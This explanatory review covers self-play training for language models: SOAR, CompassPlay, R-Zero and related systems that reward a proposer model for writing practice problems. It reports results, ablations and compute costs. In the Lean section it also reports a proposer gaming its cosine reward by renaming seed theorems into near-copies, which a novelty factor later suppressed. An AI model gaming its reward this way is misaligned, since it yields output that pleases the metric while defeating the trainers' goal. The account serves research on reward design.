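Absolute Zero uses the solve rate as a low-compute substitute for the improvement that practice on a problem would bring. Two systems from 2026, SOAR and CompassPlay, try to reward the improvement itself. SOAR trains a copy of the solver and measures how much it gains, while CompassPlay estimates the gain from a single calculation.

### Equal difficulty, unequal value

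Suppose the solver gets each of two problems right in four of eight attempts. One is a long multiplication, and its wrong answers come from carrying errors. The other asks for the smallest value of x² − 6x + 11, which the solver finds by rewriting the expression as (x − 3)² + 2. Under GRPO, every right answer to either problem has an advantage of +1 and every wrong answer −1. But training on the first problem makes careful carrying more likely, while training on the second makes completing the square more likely. If the solver is weak at quadratics, the second problem is far more useful.

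A learnability reward depends only on the solve rate, which determines the advantages. The direction in which the weights move depends on the content of the answers, which the reward does not measure.

According to *CasePlay* (2026), which turns medical case reports into questions, medical questions of similar difficulty also "can differ substantially in the reasoning they elicit". *CasePlay* therefore gives the proposer extra reward for questions that combine several clinical clues, take several steps and offer plausible wrong options. The solver model rates these qualities using a marking scheme, so the extra reward reflects the model's estimate of a question's usefulness rather than measured learning.

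### SOAR: train a copy and measure the gain

In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could get past a learning plateau by writing its own problems. They collected competition maths problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, had failed in all of 128 attempts. A model learns very little from such problems through ordinary reinforcement learning.

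MATH had 719 of these problems, and HARP, another competition set, had 1,428. Half of these problems from each set became reference problems, and the other half became test problems. The proposer and solver started as copies of the same model. Each step of SOAR went as follows.

1. **Propose.** The proposer writes 256 questions with answers. Its prompt names broad topics, such as algebra and number theory, but includes no sample problems. The trainer divides the questions into four sets of 64.
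2. **Practise.** For each set, the trainer makes four copies of the solver and trains each one for ten steps.
3. **Measure.** Every copy attempts 64 reference problems. The set's reward is the copies' average accuracy minus the accuracy of the solver before practice.
4. **Update.** All 64 questions in a set earn that reward. The trainer updates the proposer and normally discards the copies.
5. **Promote.** When the average reward over three steps exceeds 0.01, a copy trained on the best set becomes the new solver.

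Promotion keeps the proposer from earning reward indefinitely for teaching the same thing. In one run on HARP, the reward rose until a promotion, then fell because the new solver had less to gain from similar questions. It rose again about 50 steps later as the proposer found different ones.

The reward carries little information. One extra right answer among the 64 reference problems raises it by 0.016, so promotion requires an average gain of less than one answer. Using four copies per set reduces the noise, but the reward still doesn't show which of the 64 questions helped.

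#### Results on problems the model had always failed

The researchers tested the questions by training fresh solvers on them together with the hard reference problems. The table shows the percentage of test problems that a solver got right at least once in 32 attempts. OlympiadBench, a third set of competition problems, was not used to train the proposers. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for proposers trained with MATH and the second for those trained with HARP.

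| Practice material added to the hard problems | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9.6 | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| 128 questions from a proposer with a learnability reward | 14.1 | 9.6 | 9.1 |
| 128 questions from SOAR's trained proposer | 19.1 | 11.2 | 9.0 / 11.1 |
| The questions that led to promotions in SOAR | 18.9 | 12.3 | 10.6 / 12.0 |
| 128 human-written MATH problems | 21.8 | 11.9 | 14.6 |

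On MATH, the questions that led to promotions raised the score by 9.3 points over direct training. That was 75% of the gain from adding MATH's full training set of 6,750 human-written problems. Quadrupling the attempts per problem in direct training raised its score only from 9.6% to 12.4%.

These problems are still very hard for the model. With a single attempt, the promotion questions raised accuracy on MATH from 0.5% to 1.7%. The untrained model scores 7.5% with 32 attempts. Sundaram and colleagues explain in a web summary of the work that its score is above zero because 128 failures do not prove that success is impossible.

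The trained proposer had learned to write useful exercises but was no better than the original model at solving the hard problems, which suggests that the two abilities are largely separate. Some sets of questions from the untrained proposer worked just as well, so training seems mostly to have made the proposer produce good sets more reliably.

#### How the learnability reward went wrong

The learnability baseline kept SOAR's procedure for writing and grouping questions but changed the reward. The solver attempted each question 32 times, and the trainer scored the question with Absolute Zero's formula. Each set's reward was the average score of its 64 questions.

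This reward did worse than SOAR's on MATH and HARP, and its results varied more. One of the three proposers trained with it wrote questions that produced little or no progress in solvers on any of the three test sets. Three proposers are too few to estimate how often this happens.

Sundaram and colleagues then measured the variety of the questions with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a collection contains. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge whether each question made sense and had a correct answer.

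| | Untrained proposer | Learnability reward | SOAR's trained proposer | SOAR's promotion questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distinct ideas in 128 questions | 34.9 | 10.8 | 32.0 / 34.7 | 28.3 |
| Well-posed questions | 53.6% | 63.5% | 70.0% | 64.6% |
| Questions with correct answers | 23.2% | 55.5% | 36.5% | 32.8% |
| Ambiguous questions | 42.4% | 33.6% | 21.3% | 31.3% |

The baseline's answers were correct far more often than SOAR's, but its questions helped the solver less. Its questions had also lost about 69% of their variety, and the loss grew as its reward rose. Sundaram and colleagues think this lack of variety is the likely reason for the baseline's weaker results, though they did not test the effect of varying diversity alone.

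Difficulty may also have played a part. With the 32 attempts used here, a reward of this form peaks when the solver has about an 11% chance of success, compared with 26% for Absolute Zero's eight. "Success" here also meant matching the proposer's own answer, which no Python interpreter checked. The experiment is therefore a fair comparison of two rewards within SOAR, but only indirect evidence about Absolute Zero.

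Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) saw a similar narrowing in another system. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, they trained a proposer to write tasks that the solver would get right one to three times in eight. To save computing, they replaced the solver's attempts with a probe, a small classifier that predicts the outcome from a language model's internal activity. For one small solver, the share of coding tasks in the target range rose from 10.1% to 20.0%, but the proposer also tended to collapse onto one topic. Taking the lowest score from several probes reduced the problem. This suggests that the quirks of a single probe caused some of the narrowing, so the difficulty target may not be the only cause.

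Oddly, even questions with wrong answers helped. One question from a SOAR run asks for the value of x in f(x) = (x² + 1)/(x − 1) and gives the answer as 2, although there is no equation to solve. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that for a model stuck on a plateau, a question's concepts and structure matter more than its exact answer. Wilson and colleagues found that unrelated labelling errors partly cancel out, which is consistent with this.

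SOAR's reward did not remove ambiguous questions either. Each set of 64 questions receives a single reward, so an ambiguous question gets as much as the best question in its set even if it doesn't help the solver.

The method also takes a lot of compute. Training a proposer with 3 billion parameters took 48 to 60 hours on 32 high-end Nvidia GPUs, or roughly 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours.

### CompassPlay: estimate the gain from gradients

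*CompassPlay* scores each problem separately without training any copies. It uses the loss, a number that falls as the model gives more probability to a correct solution. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss rises as each of the model's weights increases. Training moves the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient.

Let θ be the solver's weights, g the gradient for a proposed problem with a verified solution, and η a small learning rate. Training on the problem changes the weights from θ to θ − ηg. The estimate then takes three steps.

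1. Let L(θ) be the loss on a set of reference solutions. The value of practising the problem is the resulting fall in that loss:

   U = L(θ) − L(θ − ηg).

2. Let g_ref be the gradient of L. Over a small step, a loss changes by roughly its gradient times the movement of the weights, so

   L(θ − ηg) ≈ L(θ) − η⟨g, g_ref⟩.

   Here ⟨g, g_ref⟩ is the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.

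3. Substituting this into the first formula gives

   U ≈ η⟨g, g_ref⟩.

The inner product is positive if practising the problem would also improve the reference solutions, zero if it would make no difference, and negative if it would make them worse. The approximation holds only for small steps because the error grows with η². The trainer recalculates both gradients as the solver changes, so a problem's value can change too.

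#### From inner product to cosine

CompassPlay does not use the inner product as its reward. A model with only two weights might have a reference gradient of (4, 3), with a gradient of (8, −6) for problem A and (0.8, 0.6) for problem B.

| | Gradient | Length | Inner product with (4, 3) | Cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problem A | (8, −6) | 10 | 14 | 0.28 |
| Problem B | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 5 | 1 |

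B points in exactly the right direction, but A has the larger inner product because its gradient is ten times as long. A proposer could therefore raise its reward by writing problems with long gradients, even if they were no more relevant. The cosine removes this incentive by dividing by both lengths:

cos(g, g_ref) = ⟨g, g_ref⟩ / (‖g‖ · ‖g_ref‖).

The cosine measures whether practice moves the solver in the right direction, but it leaves out how much the solver would gain. By the derivation above, a step on A would reduce the reference loss more than a step of the same size η on B.

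A mastered problem could have a tiny gradient and still have a cosine of 1, so CompassPlay keeps the solve rate as a filter. Only problems the solver gets right in some but not all of eight attempts can earn the alignment reward.

With one run each, the cosine outperformed the inner product by 2.3 points in coding and 3.0 in maths over the last quarter of training. The inner product led in maths until about step 160, so a shorter run might have given a different result.

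#### Gains over Absolute Zero's reward

The main test used Absolute Zero's training loop with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder and changed only the proposer's reward. The reference set was 32 MATH problems with known solutions, which the proposer never saw. The solver still trained only on problems about code.

| Test | Absolute Zero's reward | CompassPlay's reward | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
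| Coding, last quarter of 200 steps | 56.9 | 58.4 | 1.5 |
| Maths, last quarter of 200 steps | 47.7 | 50.4 | 2.7 |
| Coding, after 69 GPU-hours | 56.9 | 57.9 | 1.0 |
| Maths, after 69 GPU-hours | 48.1 | 48.8 | 0.7 |

Each figure averages three runs. The coding gain is the more secure of the two, because the runs with each reward agreed closely. The CompassPlay runs differed more in maths, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points, which is larger than the gain. (A run that trained only the solver did about as well in maths as Absolute Zero's reward.)

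Part of the advantage comes from extra compute. Calculating the gradients made each step about a third longer, so 200 steps took 95 GPU-hours instead of 71. The lower half of the table shows that the lead shrinks when compute is equal. After 40 GPU-hours, Absolute Zero's reward was ahead in both subjects.

The reward favoured coding problems whose gradients resembled those of MATH problems, so it targeted maths, although the paper describes maths as out of domain because the solver practised only on code. An improvement in maths is therefore evidence that choosing problems this way worked, more than evidence of general ability.

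#### The comparison with SOAR

CompassPlay reimplements SOAR because no public code was available. This version of SOAR used 109 GPU-hours for 20 steps, about 11 times as much per step as CompassPlay. Each of its steps needed 16 separate training runs, and the 256 proposed problems received only two to four different rewards.

The comparison of accuracy is less convincing. The reimplemented SOAR finished at 42.2 in coding and 33.2 in maths, below the untrained model's 46.6 and 40.5. It ran only once, for a tenth of the original number of steps, and differed from the original method in five ways. Training made the model worse, so the method probably did not transfer to the new setting, and these scores are weak evidence of how good SOAR's reward is.

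#### Near-copies in Lean

CompassPlay's experiment in Lean shows how a reward based on progress can go wrong. It used the 3,323 theorems and an adapted version of the training system from Bailey and colleagues at Stanford. The proposer wrote a new theorem based on a seed, a theorem that the solver had already proved. There were no outside reference proofs, so the reference gradient came from the solver's own proof of the seed.

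A copy of the seed has nearly the same proof, and therefore nearly the same gradient, so copying is the easiest way to get a cosine close to 1. The proposer learned to copy, and by round 75, 96% of the theorems eligible for reward were near-copies, sharing more than 80% of their distinct symbols and words with the seed. With a reward based only on difficulty, the share of near-copies had dropped below 1% by round 40. A closer check at round 39 found that 77.5% of the eligible theorems were the seed with its names changed.

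SOAR reports the same problem in early trials, where the proposer often collapsed into copying the sample questions in its prompt.

The CompassPlay team fixed the problem by multiplying the cosine by a novelty factor:

reward = cos(g, g_ref) × (1 − J),

where J is the overlap between the two statements, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical vocabulary. A renamed copy with a cosine of 0.95 and an overlap of 0.9 now earns 0.095. A fresh theorem with a cosine of 0.4 and an overlap of 0.3 earns 0.28. Near-copies stayed below 0.5% from round 60 to round 150.

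With the novelty factor, the solver proved as many theorems in 93 rounds as it did in 150 with the difficulty reward, and used 40% fewer GPU-hours. But the final totals were close, at 2,031 theorems against 2,010, and each method had only one run.

Compared with the difficulty reward, and averaged over rounds 15 to 115, the solver was 7.9 theorems behind when the proposer was rewarded for novelty alone, 3.1 ahead when it was rewarded for the cosine alone, and 13.6 ahead when it was rewarded for both. These differences are small on a list of 3,323 theorems. Since the proposer rewarded for the cosine alone wrote mostly copies and did no visible harm, much of the solver's progress in this set-up may not have depended on what the proposer wrote.

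### What happens to the reward as the solver learns

INFUSER, which Chen and colleagues published three months before CompassPlay, uses a similar idea. Its proposer reads a textbook passage and writes a question with an answer. The reward is also a cosine, but it compares the reference gradient with the update that the solver's training algorithm would make after rescaling each weight's step. The reference set is 800 science questions.

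The proposer's reward started positive, fell within about 20 steps, and stayed close to zero while the solver kept improving. To find out why, the researchers froze the solver and trained the proposer against it. The reward then rose overall, from 0.00045 to 0.00082. In normal training, the solver learned from useful questions, which made similar questions less useful.

This pattern looks more like interest than a fixed taste for difficulty does. A lesson loses its value once the solver has absorbed it, and the proposer has to look for another. But a reward that hovers near zero is also easily swamped by noise, and several of INFUSER's other results show how delicate the estimate is:

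- With the plain gradient, which CompassPlay uses, the solver's scores in maths and general reasoning fell back to about the level reached with a frozen proposer.
- With only 100 or 200 reference questions, the average score was 32.1 or 32.4, below the 33.2 for a frozen proposer. With all 800 it was 33.5.
- A solver trained directly on the 800 reference questions scored 38.4% on other questions from the same source, and INFUSER's solver scored 39.2%.

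Most of these comparisons rest on single runs, and the score differences are small. CompassPlay reported gains with plain gradients and 32 reference problems, which may mean verified code suits the method better than textbook questions with unreliable answers. In the last result listed, practising on the target questions themselves did almost as well as using a proposer, so it is unclear how much the proposer adds.

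*Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of reward to software repair. After three rounds, its model solved 50.4% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, up from 42.6%. An adapted version of the bug-writing system from Wei, Sun and colleagues solved 47.0%. But *Socratic-SWE* also gave its proposer written summaries of the solver's past failures, and removing those summaries lowered the score by 4.2 points. The paper does not report a run without the gradient reward, so the reward's share of the improvement is unknown.

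### Progress toward someone else's problems

The strongest objection to treating Absolute Zero and R-Zero as self-directed learners was that neither measures learning progress. SOAR does measure it, by comparing a solver before and after practice. CompassPlay only estimates it, so the objection still applies there, but weakly.

But neither system measures progress on the problems the proposer sets. In Oudeyer and colleagues' theory, and in MAGELLAN, a learner keeps practising an activity because it is getting better at that activity. SOAR's proposer earns reward for a question about garden paths only if practising it helps with competition problems the proposer has never seen. If the solver quickly improved at a puzzle that helped with nothing else, a curious learner would keep practising it, but SOAR's proposer would earn no reward. A question with a wrong answer, which the solver never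 masters, can still earn full reward in SOAR if practising it helps with the competition problems.

People chose the problems used to measure the solver's improvement. Sundaram and colleagues selected problems that their model always failed, and the CompassPlay team selected 32 problems from MATH. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on which validation tasks they trust. A proposer trained this way may invent excellent exercises and respond closely to what the solver has learned, but it does not choose what the solver is meant to get better at.

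CompassPlay's Lean version comes closest to working without an outside target, because its reference proofs are the solver's own. But researchers fixed the list of theorems, and the trainer picked the seeds. A proof the solver has already found is also a poor measure of progress, since the surest way to match it is to repeat it. The researchers also chose to add the novelty factor that stopped this copying.

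An outside aim does not rule out interest. A student working toward an exam can become absorbed in a problem, which then becomes worth pursuing for its own sake. Neither reward allows for this, because a proposed problem is worth only what it adds to performance on the reference set.

A trainer could test a version without this limitation in Absolute Zero, which already keeps a pool of programs that its proposer wrote and Python checked. The trainer could hold some of these programs back as the reference set and reward the proposer when practice on new problems improved the solver's results on that set. Python would still decide which answers were right. The trainer would have to keep the reference programs out of the proposer's prompt, or copying would probably return. The experiment would also show whether the model settles into a small family of programs that help only with one another.

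## How much training the proposer adds

A trainer can stop rewarding the proposer and change nothing else, so that the proposer still writes problems and the solver still practises on them. If the solver improves nearly as much without the proposer's reward, its test scores are poor evidence that the proposer has learned what is worth practising.

Removing the proposer's reward has a different effect in each system. R-Zero's proposer has its own weights, so without a reward it never changes. Absolute Zero's proposer shares its weights with the solver, so it keeps changing as the solver learns. Comparing R-Zero with and without this reward therefore tests whether the proposer needs to change at all. The same comparison in Absolute Zero tests only whether the reward matters.

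The table shows how many points each solver gained over its starting model. The R-Zero figures come from Huang and colleagues, the Absolute Zero figures from Zhao and colleagues, and the figures for the Absolute Zero rerun from *CompassPlay*.

| Experiment | Does the unrewarded proposer change? | Gain without the reward | Gain with it | Share achieved without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-4B, maths | No | 2.4 | 7.4 | 33% |
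| R-Zero, Qwen3-8B, maths | No | 3.5 | 5.1 | 68% |
| R-Zero, OctoThinker-3B, maths | No | 0.9 | 2.7 | 32% |
| R-Zero, OctoThinker-8B, maths | No | 0.6 | 2.1 | 27% |
| Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-7B, coding | Yes | 2.8 | 3.2 | 88% |
| Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-7B, maths | Yes | 8.5 | 10.9 | 78% |
| Rerun, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, coding | Yes | 8.4 | 10.3 | 82% |
| Rerun, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, maths | Yes | 7.5 | 7.2 | 104% |

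(The R-Zero gains use the individual test scores in the paper's main comparison. Averages elsewhere in the paper differ from these by up to a point.)

### R-Zero: a proposer that stays as it began

Every solver in R-Zero's comparison had 45 updates. Training the proposer raised the maths average from 45.0 to 49.9 for Qwen3-4B, from 52.1 to 53.7 for Qwen3-8B, from 27.5 to 29.3 for OctoThinker-3B, and from 37.0 to 38.5 for OctoThinker-8B. The paper reports no repeat runs, and three of these gains are small enough that each could be due to chance, but all four models scored higher with a trained proposer.

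The largest difference, for Qwen3-4B, varied across tests. With a trained proposer, the model scored 57.3 instead of 45.0 on the AMC, an American school competition, and 52.9 instead of 45.2 on Minerva, a set of university science problems. On the two AIME exams, one score rose by 0.6 points and the other fell by 0.6.

Models also scored higher on the three general tests when the proposer was trained than when it was not, by 1.1 to 3.2 points on average. Qwen3-8B's general average fell from 32.0 to 31.3 after practice on an untrained proposer's questions, but rose to 34.5 with a trained proposer. OctoThinker-8B gained 11.3 points with a trained proposer and 9.6 with an untrained one.

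These results are the best evidence that training a proposer helps, but in addition to its difficulty reward, R-Zero penalizes repetition and gives no reward for badly formatted questions. When Huang and colleagues kept the difficulty reward and removed the repetition penalty, Qwen3-4B's maths average was 45.8, only 0.8 points above the result with an untrained proposer. Much of the benefit of training the proposer may therefore have come from teaching it to avoid repetition.

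R-Zero's filter also helps match the questions' difficulty to the solver, which one might otherwise credit entirely to the proposer, because it selects questions according to the current solver's answers. The untrained proposer's questions presumably went through the same filter, so their difficulty would also have followed the solver to some extent.

### Absolute Zero: a proposer that changes without a reward

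Zhao and colleagues tested an unrewarded proposer on the plain 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, again without reporting repeat runs. The solver's training stayed the same, and the current model kept writing the problems. Without the proposer's reward, the final score was 0.4 points lower in coding and 2.4 points lower in maths.

They conclude that training the proposer helps but "may not be the most critical factor for now". They suspect that the two jobs interfere with each other when one model learns both. If so, the proposer's reward might help more with a separate model for each job.

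Showing the proposer past problems mattered more than rewarding it. Replacing those problems with a fixed prompt lowered maths scores by 5.3 points, more than twice the drop from removing the reward. When the researchers filled the initial buffer of past problems with ones from LeetCode, a site for practising programming questions, coding scores rose faster at first but levelled off at about the same point, and maths scores were lower than usual. When they favoured recent programs in the prompt, they saw signs of collapse.

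*CompassPlay* repeated the comparison over 200 steps with the Coder version of the model, using three runs with Absolute Zero's reward but only one without it. In coding, the rewarded runs averaged 56.9 and the unrewarded run averaged 55.0. The gap is more than twice the rewarded runs' standard deviation of 0.7, but three runs give only a rough estimate of how much scores vary, and another unrewarded run might have scored higher.

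In maths, the average scores were almost equal, at 48.0 without the reward and 47.7 with it, but there were large differences on two tests. The unrewarded run scored higher on MATH500 (66.1, against 60.7 for the rewarded runs) and lower on the AMC test (37.7, against 43.9). The AMC test has only 40 questions, so the gap there amounts to two or three answers. The MATH500 gap is less likely to be chance because that test has 500 questions, though the unrewarded score still comes from a single run.

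Zhao and colleagues found most of the reward's benefit in maths, while *CompassPlay* found a benefit only in coding. The two experiments used different base models and coding tests, which could explain the difference, but so could chance. The safest reading is that Absolute Zero's reward adds between zero and about two and a half points.

Removing the reward also reduced computing time in the rerun only from 71 GPU-hours to 70. The trainer still made eight attempts at every proposed problem to estimate its difficulty, although the unrewarded run didn't use the estimate. In a rewarded run, this estimation and the reward calculation took 72 of the 163 seconds in each step. A trainer that skipped both could run about 1.8 times as many steps in the same time. Giving the unrewarded run those extra steps would better test whether the reward is worth the computing time, since they might well make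 up for a deficit of a point or two.

### Changing the reward instead of removing it

If the proposer's learned preferences were driving the solver's progress, changing those preferences should change the results. In Absolute Zero, the results mostly changed little. Zhao and colleagues added two standard measures of a program's complexity to the proposer's reward. They also tried rewarding programs that differed from the examples in the prompt, and inputs and outputs that had rarely come up before, but saw no significant difference in performance from these variety rewards. Of four ways to combine such extras with the difficulty reward, simple addition gave the steadiest runs.

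When Chae and colleagues moved the difficulty target to a 50% solve rate, accuracy fell slightly. They infer that R-Zero's gains must come from other parts of the system. Their inference is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because R-Zero measures agreement instead of correctness and trains its proposer separately.

*CompassPlay*'s gradient reward had a larger effect. It added 1.5 points in coding and 2.7 in maths, but these gains are small compared with the 8.4 and 7.5 points the solver gained without any proposer reward.

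#### What the reward does to the model

Chae and colleagues also measured how self-play changes a model's entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words and low when it nearly always picks the same one. Entropy fell during training, as it does in ordinary reinforcement learning, but it fell less in a 3-billion-parameter model whose proposer role received no updates of its own.

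They call this proposer "frozen", but it shared weights with the solver, so it still changed as the solver trained. They suggest that updating the model for both roles doubles the pressure on it. If they are right, rewarding the proposer has a drawback, because a model that settles into fixed habits explores less. They do not report this run's accuracy, so it is unclear whether the extra variety helped the solver.

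Another measure was the share of the model's weights that training left unchanged.

| Training method | 3-billion model | 7-billion model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7% | 3% |
| Absolute Zero | 59% | 46% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 98% | 94% and 98% |

Absolute Zero changed far more of the model than ordinary reinforcement learning did. Chae and colleagues suggest that this is because the model both writes problems and solves them. But they compared publicly released models that other groups had trained in different ways, and none was an Absolute Zero model with an unrewarded proposer. The difference could equally come from practising on a constantly changing set of problems.

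The paper's conclusion calls the proposer "the critical component for improvement" because it supplies varied and increasingly difficult problems. The solver does need a supply of problems, but the paper does not test whether it needs a *rewarded* proposer, and the two solver-only experiments suggest it mostly does not.

Proposers can learn to write harder questions. In *SPICE*, Liu and colleagues tested a fixed version of the solver on questions from successive versions of the proposer, and the solver's success rate fell from 55% to 35%. They also found that training the proposer alongside the solver produced larger gains than keeping the proposer fixed. Their proposer draws on documents, which give it plenty of material for harder questions.

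### When a fixed supply runs out

An untrained proposer may do well in a short run and fall behind in a long one. The longest comparison is in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, where Bailey and colleagues froze the proposer in their Lean system. Its weights were separate from the solver's, so training the solver did not change it. The most similar run with a trained proposer rewarded it based on solve rates, without the Guide. Both runs used the same prompts, number of attempts and solver training method. The paper reports no repeats of either run.

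The solver proved more theorems with the frozen proposer than through ordinary reinforcement learning. It proved even more with the trained proposer, even though that proposer, unlike the frozen one, drifted into long chains of alternatives joined by "or".

A theorem dropped out of training once the solver had mastered it. The frozen proposer kept writing the same kinds of theorem, so fewer and fewer of them were useful. As the supply of useful theorems dwindled, the system became ordinary reinforcement learning on the original list.

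Some of the trained proposer's advantage may have come from learning to format theorems correctly, which has nothing to do with interest. At the start, the proposer put its theorem in a usable format only 51.5% of the time. Training raised that rate, whereas a large part of a frozen proposer's output would have remained unusable.

As in Absolute Zero, the proposer's prompt mattered more than its training. A frozen proposer that saw the unsolved theorems helped, while a trained one that did not see them was no better than having no proposer.

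A frozen proposer can also be good enough if the underlying model is strong. Bailey and colleagues point out that AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, uses a fixed Gemini model to write practice problems when it works on a hard theorem. AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Weaker models make worse proposers when they are kept frozen. *Heterogeneous Co-Evolution Learning for Tool-Efficient Search Agents with Zero Labels* (2026) reports that when the proposer is a frozen 3-billion-parameter base model, poor tasks can accumulate and make the solver worse. That system checks tasks with only lightweight language tools, so a better filter might have prevented some of the damage.

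Several other systems did worse without proposer training. *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025) found that freezing the proposer consistently lowered results across models and tests, and attributes this to questions that stopped getting harder or more varied. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, training the proposer helped, but removing the solver's training caused one of the largest drops. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) reports a 3.2-point loss from freezing both the proposer and the solver that supplies its feedback, so the loss can't be attributed to the proposer alone.

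The supply of problems can also keep changing without training the proposer. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) has a language model write problems and then alter them, and uses the solver's results to decide which to keep. The proposer's weights stay fixed, so the method works even with a commercial model that outsiders cannot train. Switching to one such model, Claude Haiku 4.5, improved the solver further. Improving the solver may therefore require a supply of problems that adapts to it, whether or not the proposer learns.

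### What the reward is responsible for

In Absolute Zero, practice on self-made problems produced roughly four-fifths or more of the solver's gain when the proposer got no reward. In R-Zero, the same kind of practice produced about a third of the maths gain for three base models and two-thirds for the fourth. The difference probably has less to do with code versus maths than with how each proposer can adapt. Absolute Zero's proposer is given examples from a growing collection of past problems, and it shares the solver's weights, so it changes whenever the solver does. R-Zero's proposer gets the same prompt every time and has its own weights, so only its own training can change what it writes.

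Run length also matters, but longer runs do not always favor the trained proposer. In Lean, where a program checks every proof, the limits of a frozen proposer became apparent in a long run. R-Zero has no such check, and its labels became less accurate over successive rounds. Huang and colleagues ended the comparison with an untrained proposer at 45 updates, before the trained system began to decline. It is therefore unknown whether an untrained proposer would have avoided the decline or run out of useful questions.

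The most useful comparison here would be between the usual proposer and one rewarded for valid and varied problems but not for difficulty. If the solver improved as much with the second proposer, a learned preference for problems at the edge of the solver's ability would explain little of its progress.

*CompassPlay* came close to running this experiment in Lean with a run that rewarded the proposer only for novelty, though the trainer still excluded theorems that the solver never proved or that were too easy for it. The solver did only slightly worse than one trained with a proposer rewarded for difficulty. Each setup was run only once, so the gap could easily be chance.
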